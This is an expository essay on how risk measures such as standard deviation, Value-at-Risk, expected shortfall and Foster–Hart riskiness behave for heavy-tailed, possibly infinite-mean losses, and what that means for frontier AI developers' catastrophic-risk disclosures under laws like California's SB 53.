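# Risk measures for unbounded losses and the disclosure of catastrophic risk

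## What must a published measure of catastrophic risk do?

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into one number. Regulators of banks and insurers rely on such numbers, chiefly Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall. Most familiar measures work well when losses have a maximum, or at least an average that stabilizes as data accumulate, but losses from some catastrophes may have neither.

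Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have to report on catastrophic risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, covers the transparency laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for them. California's law, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It sets no upper limit on the loss. The full definition is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a developer who wanted to give a single figure would have difficulty because nobody can name the largest possible loss.

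*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the fact that analysts cannot list the catastrophes frontier AI might cause, because nobody has thought of some of them. In fields such as medicine, most of what can go wrong is already known. A regulator who worries that a new drug may harm the liver knows what liver damage is and what it costs, and mainly needs to find out how likely the drug is to cause it. The paper points out that the standard insurance model, which adds up the sizes of however many events happen in a period, needs a distribution for the size of one event, and nobody can specify that without some idea of what could go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team invent detailed scenarios while underwriters price them. They take the idea from terrorism insurance, where a 2024 federal data call gave insurers enough detail to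 calculate their losses from an imaginary attack, specifying a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and a wind direction. They expect repeated exercises to shrink the share of catastrophes nobody has imagined, but do not claim that the exercises will eliminate it.

Safety engineering and insurance have no ready answer. Safety engineers combine the probability of a hazard with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the severity would appear to be infinite if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe. The product of the two is then infinite, however small the probability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) recounts that insurers have traditionally made a maximum possible loss one of their criteria for covering a risk. The public, unlike an insurer, cannot decline a risk that fails this criterion.

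### Losses and exceedance curves

A loss, written L, is the harm in a stated period, measured in money or lives and expressed as a positive number. The definition includes the period because a 1% chance per year and a 1% chance per decade are very different risks, and a figure without a period means little. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, models insurance over a single period, such as six months or a year, in which the size of the loss is random.

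The distribution of L gives the probability of each possible loss. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of no loss next year, a 9% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $50 million. Its mean loss, the sum of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, is $590,000, which is not one of the possible losses. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about $5 million.

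An exceedance curve gives the same information in a form better suited to catastrophes. For every size x, it plots the exceedance probability, the chance that L is larger than x. For this company, the curve is at 10% for sizes below $1 million, drops to 1% between $1 million and $50 million, and is zero from $50 million upwards. For any loss that cannot be negative, the area under the curve is the mean. Here the area is 10% of $1 million plus 1% of the next $49 million, which is again $590,000. Treating the mean as an area makes the problem with very large losses easy to see.

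If the curve reaches zero at some size, the loss is bounded and its mean, which is the area under the curve, is finite. If the curve never reaches zero, the loss is unbounded, meaning that it has some chance of exceeding any given size. An unbounded loss can still have a finite mean, provided the curve falls fast enough for the area under it to be finite. If the curve falls too slowly, the mean is infinite.

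The usual model for slowly falling tails is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum loss m, its exceedance probability is

P(L > x) = (m / x)^α

where α, the tail index, fixes how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times larger is 10^α times less likely to be exceeded. With a minimum of $1 billion the formula gives the following.

| Tail index α | Chance of more than $10 billion | Chance of more than $100 billion | Chance of more than $1 trillion | Mean loss |
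|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | $2 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 32 | infinite |

At α = 2, the stretch of the curve from $1 billion to $10 billion adds $0.9 billion to the mean, the stretch from $10 billion to $100 billion adds $0.09 billion, and later stretches add very little. At α = 1, every tenfold stretch adds $2.3 billion, so the total grows without limit. In general, the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. Chen and Wang (2024) state this rule for averages of every power of the loss in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*.

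Infinite means can arise in ordinary situations. Chen and Wang give the example of the reciprocal of a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a walker's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 mile an hour, the time in hours to walk a mile is the reciprocal of that speed. It follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so the expected time is infinite.

Chen and Wang accept that real losses are bounded, since there is only so much wealth to destroy and there are only so many people. They still defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better over the range that matters. A finite average in the records does not refute such a model, as *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) also stresses, because any finite list of losses has a finite average. The model predicts that the average will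 keep climbing as the list gets longer.

How often do real losses behave like this? Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α:

- 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses
- about 0.7 for some wind catastrophes
- 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents
- 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses
- below 1 for deaths in pandemics

Estimates of this kind are rough because they depend on the few largest observations. In a study of banks' operational losses that Chen and Wang cite, six of eight business lines had an estimate below 1, but only two were significantly below it at the 95% level. None of these figures comes from an AI catastrophe. The cyber losses are probably the closest comparison, since SB 53 includes certain cyberattacks by AI models among the ways a catastrophe could happen, though those studies cover losses that firms have already suffered. This evidence is enough to make an infinite mean a serious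 possibility for AI risk, so a measure that fails when the mean is infinite is a poor choice for a standard form of disclosure.

### When is one risk worse than another?

Some comparisons between risks are beyond dispute even before we choose a measure. Suppose risk A has a 4% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, while risk B has a 3% chance of losing $1 billion and a 2% chance of losing $10 billion. Otherwise, neither loses anything. Both have a 5% chance of some loss, but the chance of losing more than $1 billion is 1% under A and 2% under B. The chance of exceeding a given loss is never higher under A than under B, and for some losses it is lower. This is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it makes A the better risk.

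A lottery with 100 tickets shows why nobody should disagree that B is worse than A. Ninety-five tickets cost nothing under either risk. Three cost $1 billion under both, and one costs $10 billion under both. The last ticket costs $1 billion under A and $10 billion under B. The holder of B is never better off than the holder of A, and is $9 billion worse off on one ticket. Chen and Wang cite the general theorem that whenever one loss dominates another in this way, a single lottery can represent both, with the dominating loss never the larger.

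In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a person assigns a badness v(L) to each loss L and ranks risks by their average badness, E[v(L)]. If v rises with L, the person prefers less loss to more. A dominates B in the first-order sense exactly when everyone with a rising v prefers A or is indifferent. This agreement is very useful in a public document, because insurers, officials and residents all read a developer's report, and the developer cannot know how each of them weighs a large loss against a small one. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) accordingly treats first-order dominance as the strongest of the commonly used comparisons. The ranking also holds outside expected-utility theory, for any preference that depends only on the distribution of losses and favours smaller ones. An important exception for AI risks is that people who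 object to unclear probabilities as such may still disagree with the ranking.

Second-order stochastic dominance ranks more pairs of risks than first-order dominance because it also assumes that the reader is risk-averse. Each extra dollar of loss hurts such a reader at least as much as the one before, so v curves upwards. For example, a 10% chance of losing $2 billion has the same mean loss, $200 million, as a 5% chance of losing $1 billion plus a 5% chance of losing $3 billion. First-order dominance cannot rank these two risks, because the first is more likely to exceed $1 billion (10% against 5%) but only the second can exceed $2 billion. Second-order dominance ranks the second as worse. With v(L) = L² and L in billions of dollars, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.5, and every other upward-curving v gives the same order or a tie.

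We can check this without trying every v by comparing the risks' expected excess at each threshold t. The expected excess is the average amount by which the loss exceeds t, counting zero when it does not. One risk is better in the second-order sense if its expected excess is never higher than the other's and is lower for at least one t. At a threshold of $2 billion, the concentrated risk has an expected excess of zero and the spread-out risk has one of $50 million.

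Expected excess is the area under the exceedance curve to the right of t, so it is infinite at every t when a loss has an infinite mean. Second-order dominance therefore cannot separate two such losses. Chen and Wang contrast this with first-order dominance, which always works because it compares probabilities rather than averages. If only one of the two losses has an infinite mean, no risk-averse expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer it, even if the chance of it causing any loss at all is one in a trillion. Chen and Wang suggest a partial repair, which is to compare the badness of the two losses at each probability level and average the differences. Under this rule, a loss that dominates in the first-order sense still ranks ahead when the average badness of both losses is infinite.

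### Crossing curves

For many pairs of risks, neither order ranks one above the other. Suppose a "frequent" risk has a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe and a "rare" risk has a 1% yearly chance. The size of each catastrophe follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 billion, with α = 3 for the frequent risk and α = 2 for the rare one.

| Loss in a year | Frequent risk | Rare risk |
|---|---|---|
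| At least $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| More than $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than $100 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| More than $1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

The curves cross at $10 billion. The frequent risk is more likely to cause a loss of a given size below that point, and the rare risk is more likely to cause one above it, by a factor of 100 at $1 trillion. Second-order dominance does not rank the two risks either, because the frequent risk has the higher mean loss ($150 million against $20 million) but the lower expected excess over any threshold above $5 billion. Sensible people can disagree about which risk is preferable.

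Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, calls second-order dominance clear and uncontroversial, but very partial because it cannot compare most pairs of gambles. (Hart writes gains as positive numbers.) Hart instead asks which gambles a person would refuse, given current wealth, and derives two complete orders, each of which ranks every pair of gambles. One corresponds to the Aumann–Serrano index and the other to Foster–Hart riskiness, and the two sometimes disagree. Hart's gambles take finitely many values, so each has a largest loss.

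A regulator who sets a limit needs a single number to compare with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) models how often a harmful sequence starts, how likely it is to run its course and how much harm follows, and part of its appeal is that the results can be compared with such limits. A risk tolerance stated only in words leaves a great deal open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the framework goes no further than an undefined "severe harm". But when the curves for two risks cross, dominance does not rank them, and a single number ranks them only by convention. Someone has to decide how much a trillion-dollar loss counts against a billion-dollar one, and it is better to know who decided and how.

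### Five tests for a published figure

At minimum, a published measure must never give a worse distribution a better figure. Chen and Wang call this monotonicity: if the exceedance curve of one loss is nowhere above that of another, its figure must not be higher. A measure without this property can give a developer a better figure for making every bad outcome more likely. Monotonicity is a weak requirement, since a rule that assigns the number 7 to every risk satisfies it. A stricter version requires a strictly higher figure when the distribution is strictly worse, and the same can be required with second-order dominance, where that order still works.

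The figure should also stay finite and informative when nobody can put a bound on the losses. If two developers each report "infinite", a reader learns that both tails are heavy but cannot tell which developer poses the greater danger. A finite figure can still fail if it is finite only because somebody picked a convenient maximum loss, and it changes whenever that maximum changes.

A published measure must also reflect the size of the worst losses. If developers reported only the chance of a loss of at least $1 billion, roughly the floor in SB 53, the rare risk in the table above would look ten times safer than the frequent one, and the report would not show how the two compare at $1 trillion. An incident with 60 deaths would count the same as one with 60 million. This is a serious fault in a report on catastrophe, and a measure can have it even if it passes both of the tests above.

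A published measure should let readers combine the figures for separate risks. SB 53 covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. Several developers may each assess these risks separately, so a reader who wants the total needs a rule for deriving a joint figure, or at least an upper limit, from the separate ones. Means add up exactly, when they exist. Under other measures, pooled risks can be worse than single ones. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* proves that a weighted average of independent, identically distributed Pareto losses with infinite mean is worse, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, than one such loss alone.

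Lastly, an outsider must be able to check the figure. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. A verifier cannot check a number alone, so the disclosure must also include the period, the unit of loss, the assumed distribution and the data behind it. Outsiders can then check part of the figure against observed harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage while yearly harm estimates show no change, which would prompt a review. This works for harms that occur every year, but no one can confirm or refute a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 by counting catastrophes within a lifetime. For the far tail, an outsider can therefore examine only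 the inputs and the reasoning.

This last test is in tension with the demand for sensitivity to the worst losses, because the more a measure depends on the far end of the curve, the more it depends on the part with the fewest data. It seems unlikely that any measure can fully satisfy both requirements.

### Disclosure, capital and permission

How much these tests matter depends on what the figure is for. A capital requirement sets how much money a firm must hold to pay for its losses. Once a loss has wiped the firm out, its owners have little reason to care how much larger the loss becomes. Chen and Wang mention that, for this reason, expected utility stays usable for infinite-mean losses when agents have limited liability. A capital measure that ignores losses past the point of ruin may therefore serve the owners well enough, but it would serve the public badly because the public bears the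 rest of the loss.

Measuring a model's risk is separate from deciding whether to release it. In Hart's account, a decision depends on the gains as well as the losses, and on the decision-maker's wealth and aversion to risk. A published risk figure covers only the losses, and its readers differ in wealth and attitude to risk. Risk-management standards also separate risk analysis from risk evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes analysis as the stage that establishes consequences and likelihoods, and evaluation as the later stage that determines whether the result is acceptable. A disclosure measure belongs to the analysis. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of losing more than $10 billion should therefore produce the same figure for a model that designs vaccines and for one that writes advertisements, even if hardly anyone would make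 the same decision about both.

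## Do standard deviation, Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall rank risks correctly?

Standard deviation, Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall can each rank any two losses for which they exist, but some of their rankings contradict stochastic dominance. The losses in this section all have finite means and variances; a later section drops that assumption.

### Standard deviation

Standard deviation gives the typical distance of a loss from its mean, μ:

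SD(L) = √E[(L − μ)²]

Standard deviation fails even a minimal test for ranking risks, which is to respect first-order dominance. An even chance of losing 0 or 100 is never worse than a sure loss of 100 and is better half the time, so the gamble dominates the sure loss. But the gamble has a standard deviation of 50 and the sure loss has a standard deviation of 0. A developer who used this measure would therefore report a lower risk after replacing the gamble with the sure loss.

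The problem with standard deviation is that it counts a loss below the mean as much as one equally far above it. It also doesn't depend on the general level of losses, because the formula subtracts the mean. If every possible outcome became $10 billion worse, the standard deviation would stay the same.

Adding the mean back does not fix the standard deviation's ranking of risks. Suppose the published figure is the mean plus the standard deviation, so that a sure loss of 100 scores 100. If the holder instead has a 10% chance of escaping the loss, the mean falls to 90 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 30, so the score rises to 120. Putting less weight on the standard deviation leaves the same problem at smaller chances of escape. A chance q of escaping lowers the mean by 100q and raises the standard deviation by roughly 100√q, which is far larger when q is small. *Risk Aware Benchmarking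 of Large Language Models* (2023), which uses stochastic dominance to compare language models, accordingly lists the standard deviation as inconsistent with second-order dominance.

Standard deviation responds correctly to a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from one outcome partly to a smaller loss and partly to a larger one without changing the mean. The variance equals E[L²] − μ², and a spread leaves μ alone but raises E[L²] because the square curves upwards. For the two risks with a mean of $200 million in the previous section, the standard deviation is $600 million for the concentrated one and about $680 million for the spread-out one, an order that every risk-averse reader would accept. Standard deviation therefore agrees with second-order dominance when losses have equal means, but two developers' catastrophic risks are unlikely to have equal means.

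### Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk, or VaR, at a level p such as 99% is a point on the exceedance curve:

VaR_p(L) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − p

The 99% VaR is the smallest loss at which the curve is at 1% or less. The company in the previous section had a 9% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $50 million, so its 99% VaR is $1 million. Some writers label VaR by the probability of a larger loss instead. *Risk Measures and Margining Control* (Calafiore and Massai, 2016) describes a portfolio with a one-day "5% VaR" of $1 million, which has a 5% chance of losing more than that in a day. Most people would call this a 95% VaR.

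VaR never contradicts first-order dominance. If the exceedance curve of one loss is nowhere above that of another, then at any size where the higher curve has dropped to 1%, the lower curve has too, so its VaR at that level cannot be larger. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) and *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) both state that one loss is at least as good as another in the first-order sense exactly when its VaR is no higher at any level. The full set of VaR figures therefore carries the same information as the exceedance curve, but a published VaR is usually a single point on that curve.

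VaR can violate second-order dominance. Suppose loss A is 50 with probability 2% and otherwise 0, while loss B is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Both have a mean of 1. B is a mean-preserving spread of A, because moving half of A's 2% probability from 50 up to 100 and the other half down to 0 produces B. Every risk-averse person therefore prefers A or is indifferent. The last column of the table raises B's loss from 100 to 1,000,000 and keeps its probability at 1%.

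| Measure | Loss A: 2% chance of 50 | Loss B: 1% chance of 100 | Loss B raised to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 7 | 9.95 | about 99,500 |
| 99% VaR | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 50 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The 99% VaR of A is 50 because its chance of any loss is 2%, which is above the 1% limit. B's chance of any loss is exactly 1%, so its VaR is 0, however large that loss becomes. VaR therefore falls from 50 to 0 between A and B, even though B is the worse risk.

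B sits exactly on the 1% boundary, so its 99% VaR depends on the definition. It would be 100 if VaR were defined as the smallest x for which P(L > x) is strictly below 1%. The example also works away from the boundary. If A is spread further, to a loss of 200 with probability 0.5%, the mean is still 1 and the 99% VaR is 0 under either definition.

This creates a bad incentive for a developer who has to meet a limit on 99% VaR. Replacing A with the raised version of B would reduce that VaR to zero but introduce a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000. Calafiore and Massai make a related point with two loss distributions that have the same VaR at a single level, though only one of them has a maximum loss.

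### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average of the VaR figures at all levels from p upwards:

ES_p(L) = (1 / (1 − p)) × ∫ VaR_q(L) dq, with q running from p to 1

Expected shortfall (ES) at level p is the mean loss in the worst 1 − p of cases. For the same company, the worst 1% of cases cost $50 million each, so the 99% ES is $50 million. The worst 5% consist of that 1% and another 4% that cost $1 million each, so the 95% ES is $10.8 million. ES is sometimes called Average Value at Risk or Tail Value at Risk.

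ES is consistent with first-order dominance because it averages VaR over the top levels. If one loss has a VaR no higher than another's at every level, its ES cannot be higher either.

The argument for second-order dominance takes one more step. It relies on the previous section's test, which compares the expected excess of two losses over every threshold t. We can connect ES to expected excess by taking any t and looking at the worst 1 − p of cases. In each of them the loss is at most t plus whatever it has in excess of t. Averaging over those cases gives

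ES_p(L) ≤ t + (expected excess of L over t) / (1 − p)

The two sides are equal when t is the VaR of L at level p, because every loss larger than t is among the worst cases and none of the worst cases is below t. If A is better than B in the second-order sense and t is the VaR of B, the ES of A is at most t plus 1/(1 − p) times A's expected excess over t. A's expected excess is no larger than B's, so the ES of A is at most t plus 1/(1 − p) times B's expected excess, which is the ES of B.

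For the losses in the table, t is 0, and A and B each have an expected excess of 1. Dividing by 1% gives 100, which is the ES of B and an upper limit on the ES of A. The actual ES of A is 50.

Conversely, if the ES of one loss is no higher than that of another at every level, the first loss is at least as good in the second-order sense. *Monetary Measures of Risk* therefore describes ES as characterizing second-order dominance, just as VaR characterizes first-order dominance. In *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) use this link to prove that risk-averse people will generally like a position less if someone adds a risk that loses money on average in adverse scenarios. An example is a contract that pays out in good years and charges in bad ones.

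ES at a single level can fail to distinguish a large loss from a much larger, rarer one. Compare loss B, a 1% chance of losing 100, with a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000. The second loss is a mean-preserving spread of B, but the 99% ES is 100 for both. This ES is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, so making the loss a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely leaves it unchanged. Standard deviation rises from 9.95 to about 100. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) constructs a sequence of losses like this, in which the largest loss grows without limit while ES stays the same. The 99.9% ES does distinguish this pair, at 100 for B and 1,000 for the rarer loss, but the same problem then arises within the worst 0.1%.

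### Is VaR monotonic?

The literature appears to disagree about whether VaR is monotonic. Kou and Peng state that it is monotonic with respect to first-order dominance, and Calafiore and Massai give a short proof that it is monotonic. But Foster and Hart, in the 2009 paper that introduced their riskiness measure, list VaR among the measures that are not.

These statements are compatible because the weak version of monotonicity in the previous section allows a worse risk to tie with a better one, while the strict version does not. Foster and Hart's own measure meets the strict version, since a gamble that dominates another always has lower riskiness. VaR meets only the weak version for first-order dominance. When B's loss rises from 100 to 1,000,000, B becomes worse in the first-order sense, but its 99% VaR remains 0. VaR never gives a better figure to a risk that is worse in the first-order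 sense. It does so for some risks that are worse in the second-order sense, and such cases are easy to find, as A and B show. VaR therefore fails even the weak version for second-order dominance.

If we apply the strict standard to VaR, we should also apply it to ES, which fails it too. Adding a separate 5% chance of losing 40 to loss B makes it clearly worse, but the worst 1% of cases stay the same, so the 99% ES remains 100. VaR, however, rises from 0 to 40.

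| Measure, at one level | First order, weak | First order, strict | Second order, weak | Second order, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | no | no | only at equal means | only at equal means |
| VaR | yes | no | no | no |
| ES | yes | no | yes | no |

The ties disappear if a developer reports more than one level. When one loss is strictly better than another in the first-order sense, its VaR is lower at some level, and when it is strictly better in the second-order sense, its ES is lower at some level. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (2020) proposes a rule that accepts a risk only if its ES is within a separate limit at each level. If the limits are the ES figures of a benchmark loss, a risk passes exactly when it is at least as good as the benchmark in the second-order sense.

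The same paper reports that some people consider second-order dominance too extreme, because it requires the agreement of every risk-averse person, including those whose preferences seem bizarre. A milder rule would set limits only up to some level and allow anything above it. This may be a sensible compromise for a bank, but readers of a report on catastrophic risk most need to see the levels above the cut-off.

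### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. They had financial firms in mind, and we can think of the figure ρ(L) as the money a firm must hold in reserve against L. They wrote gains as positive numbers. With losses positive, the axioms are:

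- Monotonicity: if L₁ is never larger than L₂, whatever happens, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any fixed amount c. A certain extra loss of 5 requires 5 more in reserve.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any k above 0. Doubling every loss doubles the reserve.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). Two risks held together never need more than the two reserves held separately.

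A risk measure that depends only on the distribution satisfies the monotonicity axiom exactly when it respects first-order dominance, even though the axiom compares losses outcome by outcome and dominance compares only their probabilities. This follows from the theorem in the previous section that whenever one loss dominates another, a single lottery can represent both, with one at least as large as the other in every outcome.

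ES satisfies all four axioms. The classic reference is *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, by Acerbi and Tasche. Subadditivity is the hardest of the four. Intuitively, it holds because the average of L₁ over the worst 1% of cases for the combined loss cannot exceed the average of L₁ over its own worst 1%, and the same is true of L₂.

VaR satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, but not subadditivity. In Calafiore and Massai's example, two bonds that each have a 4% chance of losing 100 each have a 95% VaR of 0, but holding both gives a 95% VaR of 100. Standard deviation is positively homogeneous. It is also subadditive, since fluctuations can offset each other and the standard deviation of a combined position never exceeds the sum of the separate standard deviations. However, it fails monotonicity and translation invariance.

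VaR's failure to satisfy subadditivity counts against it only if risk measures should be subadditive. In *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) regard monotonicity and translation invariance as broadly accepted, but subadditivity and positive homogeneity as open to dispute. A position ten times as large can be more than ten times as risky, because its owner may struggle to sell it quickly. Artzner and colleagues used this point to argue that the reserve should grow at least in proportion to the position. Subadditivity, however, implies that doubling a position at most doubles its reserve. A measure that satisfies both conditions must therefore grow exactly in proportion, so it cannot reflect the extra risk of a large position. Castagnoli and colleagues drop subadditivity and require only that the reserve grow at least in proportion, a condition that both VaR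 and ES meet.

That argument concerns assets that someone may need to sell, so it has less force for a report on deaths or damage. In such a report, the simpler reason to require positive homogeneity is that changing the unit from dollars to millions of dollars should not change the ranking. Coherence is also not enough to make a good catastrophe measure, since the mean is coherent and gives A and B the same figure.

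### The case for Value-at-Risk

VaR has remained popular despite these faults. Calafiore and Massai attribute much of its success to how easy it is to compute. They report that JP Morgan built it into its firm-wide risk system in the late 1980s and that regulators approved it for setting capital in the mid-1990s. The bank's public method, RiskMetrics, assumed that returns follow a normal distribution. For example, a $10 million position in the mark–dollar exchange rate in June 1997 had a daily standard deviation of about 0.53%, which gives a 95% VaR of $10 million × 0.0053 × 1.65 = $87,450.

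If losses are normal with a mean of zero, all three measures are fixed multiples of one another, so they rank every position identically and agree with second-order dominance. The 95% ES, for example, is about 2.06 standard deviations, or $109,000 for the same position. Assuming normal losses is reasonable for everyday trading at moderate confidence levels, but Calafiore and Massai warn that real returns have fatter tails, which makes a large difference at high levels.

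VaR also measures exactly the amount that some questions from bank regulators call for. Castagnoli and colleagues describe the 99% VaR as the least money that keeps a firm solvent in at least 99% of cases. A regulator who cares only about whether the firm fails does not need to know how large the shortfall would be.

Kou and Peng add a statistical defence of VaR. If a bank's 99% VaR is right, its losses should exceed the figure on about one day in a hundred, and a supervisor can check this by counting those days. At the time of their paper, nobody had published an equally direct test for ES. VaR is also elicitable, meaning that under some scoring rule a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true figure. Kou and Peng prove that, within a broad class of measures that includes ES, only VaR and the mean have this property. A scoring rule can assess VaR and ES as a pair, but a forecaster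 may do better on the pair and worse on ES. Small changes in the data or the model also tend to move VaR less than ES. These are serious advantages when losses are observed daily. With yearly catastrophe figures, however, losses would exceed a correct 99% VaR only about once a century, so the advantage of being able to count exceedances is mostly theoretical.

Kou and Peng recommend median shortfall, which takes the median of the losses beyond VaR, whereas ES takes their mean. The median of the worst 1% of cases is the 99.5% VaR, so median shortfall is VaR at a higher level. It raises the figure for loss B from 0 to 100, which fixes the example in the table. But a loss of 200 with probability 0.5% has a 99.5% VaR of 0, and so does a loss of 1,000,000 with the same probability. Whatever level a regulator picks, a developer can reduce the VaR to zero by making the harm rare enough, however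 large the harm becomes.

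## How much wealth makes a gamble safe to take?

*An Operational Measure of Riskiness* (Foster and Hart, 2009) defines a gamble's riskiness as the wealth below which accepting it becomes dangerous. Foster–Hart riskiness depends only on the gamble, so people with different attitudes to risk get the same figure. Unlike VaR, it is always greater than the gamble's largest possible loss, because it is the wealth needed to take the gamble safely.

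In this section gains are positive and losses are negative, as in the literature on reserve measures. A gamble, written g, is a random change in wealth with finitely many possible outcomes, a positive mean and some chance of a loss.

### A rule for avoiding bankruptcy

Imagine someone who is offered an endless series of gambles and can accept or refuse each one. They cannot borrow, and they do not know which gambles will come later. Their rule assigns each gamble a minimum wealth, and they accept the gamble only if they have at least that much. Doubling a gamble doubles its minimum. Bankruptcy here means that wealth shrinks towards zero as the offers continue.

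Foster and Hart prove that every gamble has a critical wealth R, which is the only positive solution of

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0

The rule prevents bankruptcy, whatever offers arrive, if and only if the minimum wealth it requires for each gamble is at least that gamble's R. The person must therefore refuse every gamble whose R is above their current wealth, and may refuse others. The offers can come in any order and at any size, provided they are all scaled copies of gambles on some finite list.

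For an even chance of gaining a or losing b, with a larger than b, we can solve the equation by hand. The average of two logarithms is zero when the product of the two numbers is 1, so

(1 + a/R)(1 − b/R) = 1

Multiplying out gives (a − b)/R = ab/R², and therefore

R = ab / (a − b)

An even chance of gaining $120 or losing $100 has R = 12,000/20 = $600. If the gain falls to $105, R rises to 10,500/5 = $2,100. The largest loss is the same in both cases, but the second gamble pays less on average, so a person needs more wealth to take it safely.

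The next table shows why $600 is the critical wealth for the first gamble. It gives the factor by which each outcome multiplies the holder's wealth.

| Wealth | Gain of $120 | Loss of $100 | One gain and one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $600 | 1.2 | 0.833 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 1.12 | 0.9 | 1.008 |

Suppose that later offers grow and shrink in proportion to wealth, so that these factors stay the same. Fifty gains and fifty losses then turn $200 into less than a cent, but turn $1,000 into about $1,490. Almost everyone who starts with $200 loses nearly everything, even though the average of their two factors is 1.05 and their expected wealth therefore grows by 5% with every gamble. A few extremely lucky runs account for all of that growth.

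The rule applies to current wealth at each gamble, so starting with R is not enough. Someone with $600 who takes the $120/$100 gamble and loses has $500 left, and must refuse the same gamble if offered it again.

### Why the rule works

The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, so E[log(1 + g/W)] is the average growth rate of wealth when someone with wealth W accepts g. With λ = 1/W, this becomes E[log(1 + λg)], and λ rises from zero as wealth falls from a very high level. The function is zero at λ = 0 and rises at first because g has a positive mean. It curves downwards throughout and falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches the largest loss, so it crosses zero exactly once more, at λ = 1/R. The average growth rate is therefore positive when wealth is above R and negative when wealth is below it.

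If a person refuses every gamble whose R is above their wealth, the logarithm of their wealth never has a downward tendency. Its steps are also limited in size, because every gamble is a copy of one on the finite list. A random process with these two properties cannot fall to minus infinity, so the person's wealth cannot shrink to zero.

If the person's minimum wealth for accepting some gamble is below its R, an unlucky series of offers could repeat that gamble, each time scaled so that current wealth just meets the minimum. The person accepts every offer, and the average growth rate is the same negative number each time. By the law of large numbers, wealth then shrinks to zero with probability 1, or a single loss wipes it out if the minimum is no higher than the largest loss.

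The guarantee still allows very large losses. If someone keeps accepting copies of one gamble, always at exactly the critical wealth, their wealth has no tendency to grow or shrink. It will at some point fall below 1% of its starting level and later recover. For a household or a company, a fall of that size may be as bad as bankruptcy.

### Dominance and other properties

R strictly respects first-order and second-order stochastic dominance, so if gamble g is strictly better than gamble h in either sense, R(g) is smaller than R(h). The logarithm rises with wealth and curves downwards, as a risk-averse person's utility function does, so g has a higher expected logarithm, and therefore a higher growth rate, than h. At a wealth of R(g), the growth rate is zero for g and so negative for h, which means that R(g) is below R(h). If h can lose R(g) or more, its growth rate may not exist at that wealth,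 but R(h) is still larger because R always exceeds the largest loss.

R must exceed the largest loss, L, because the equation contains log(1 − L/R), which is defined only when R is greater than L. A gamble with no largest loss therefore has no finite R. The equation also has no solution for some bounded gambles with a continuous range of outcomes, and *The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* (2013) gives an example.

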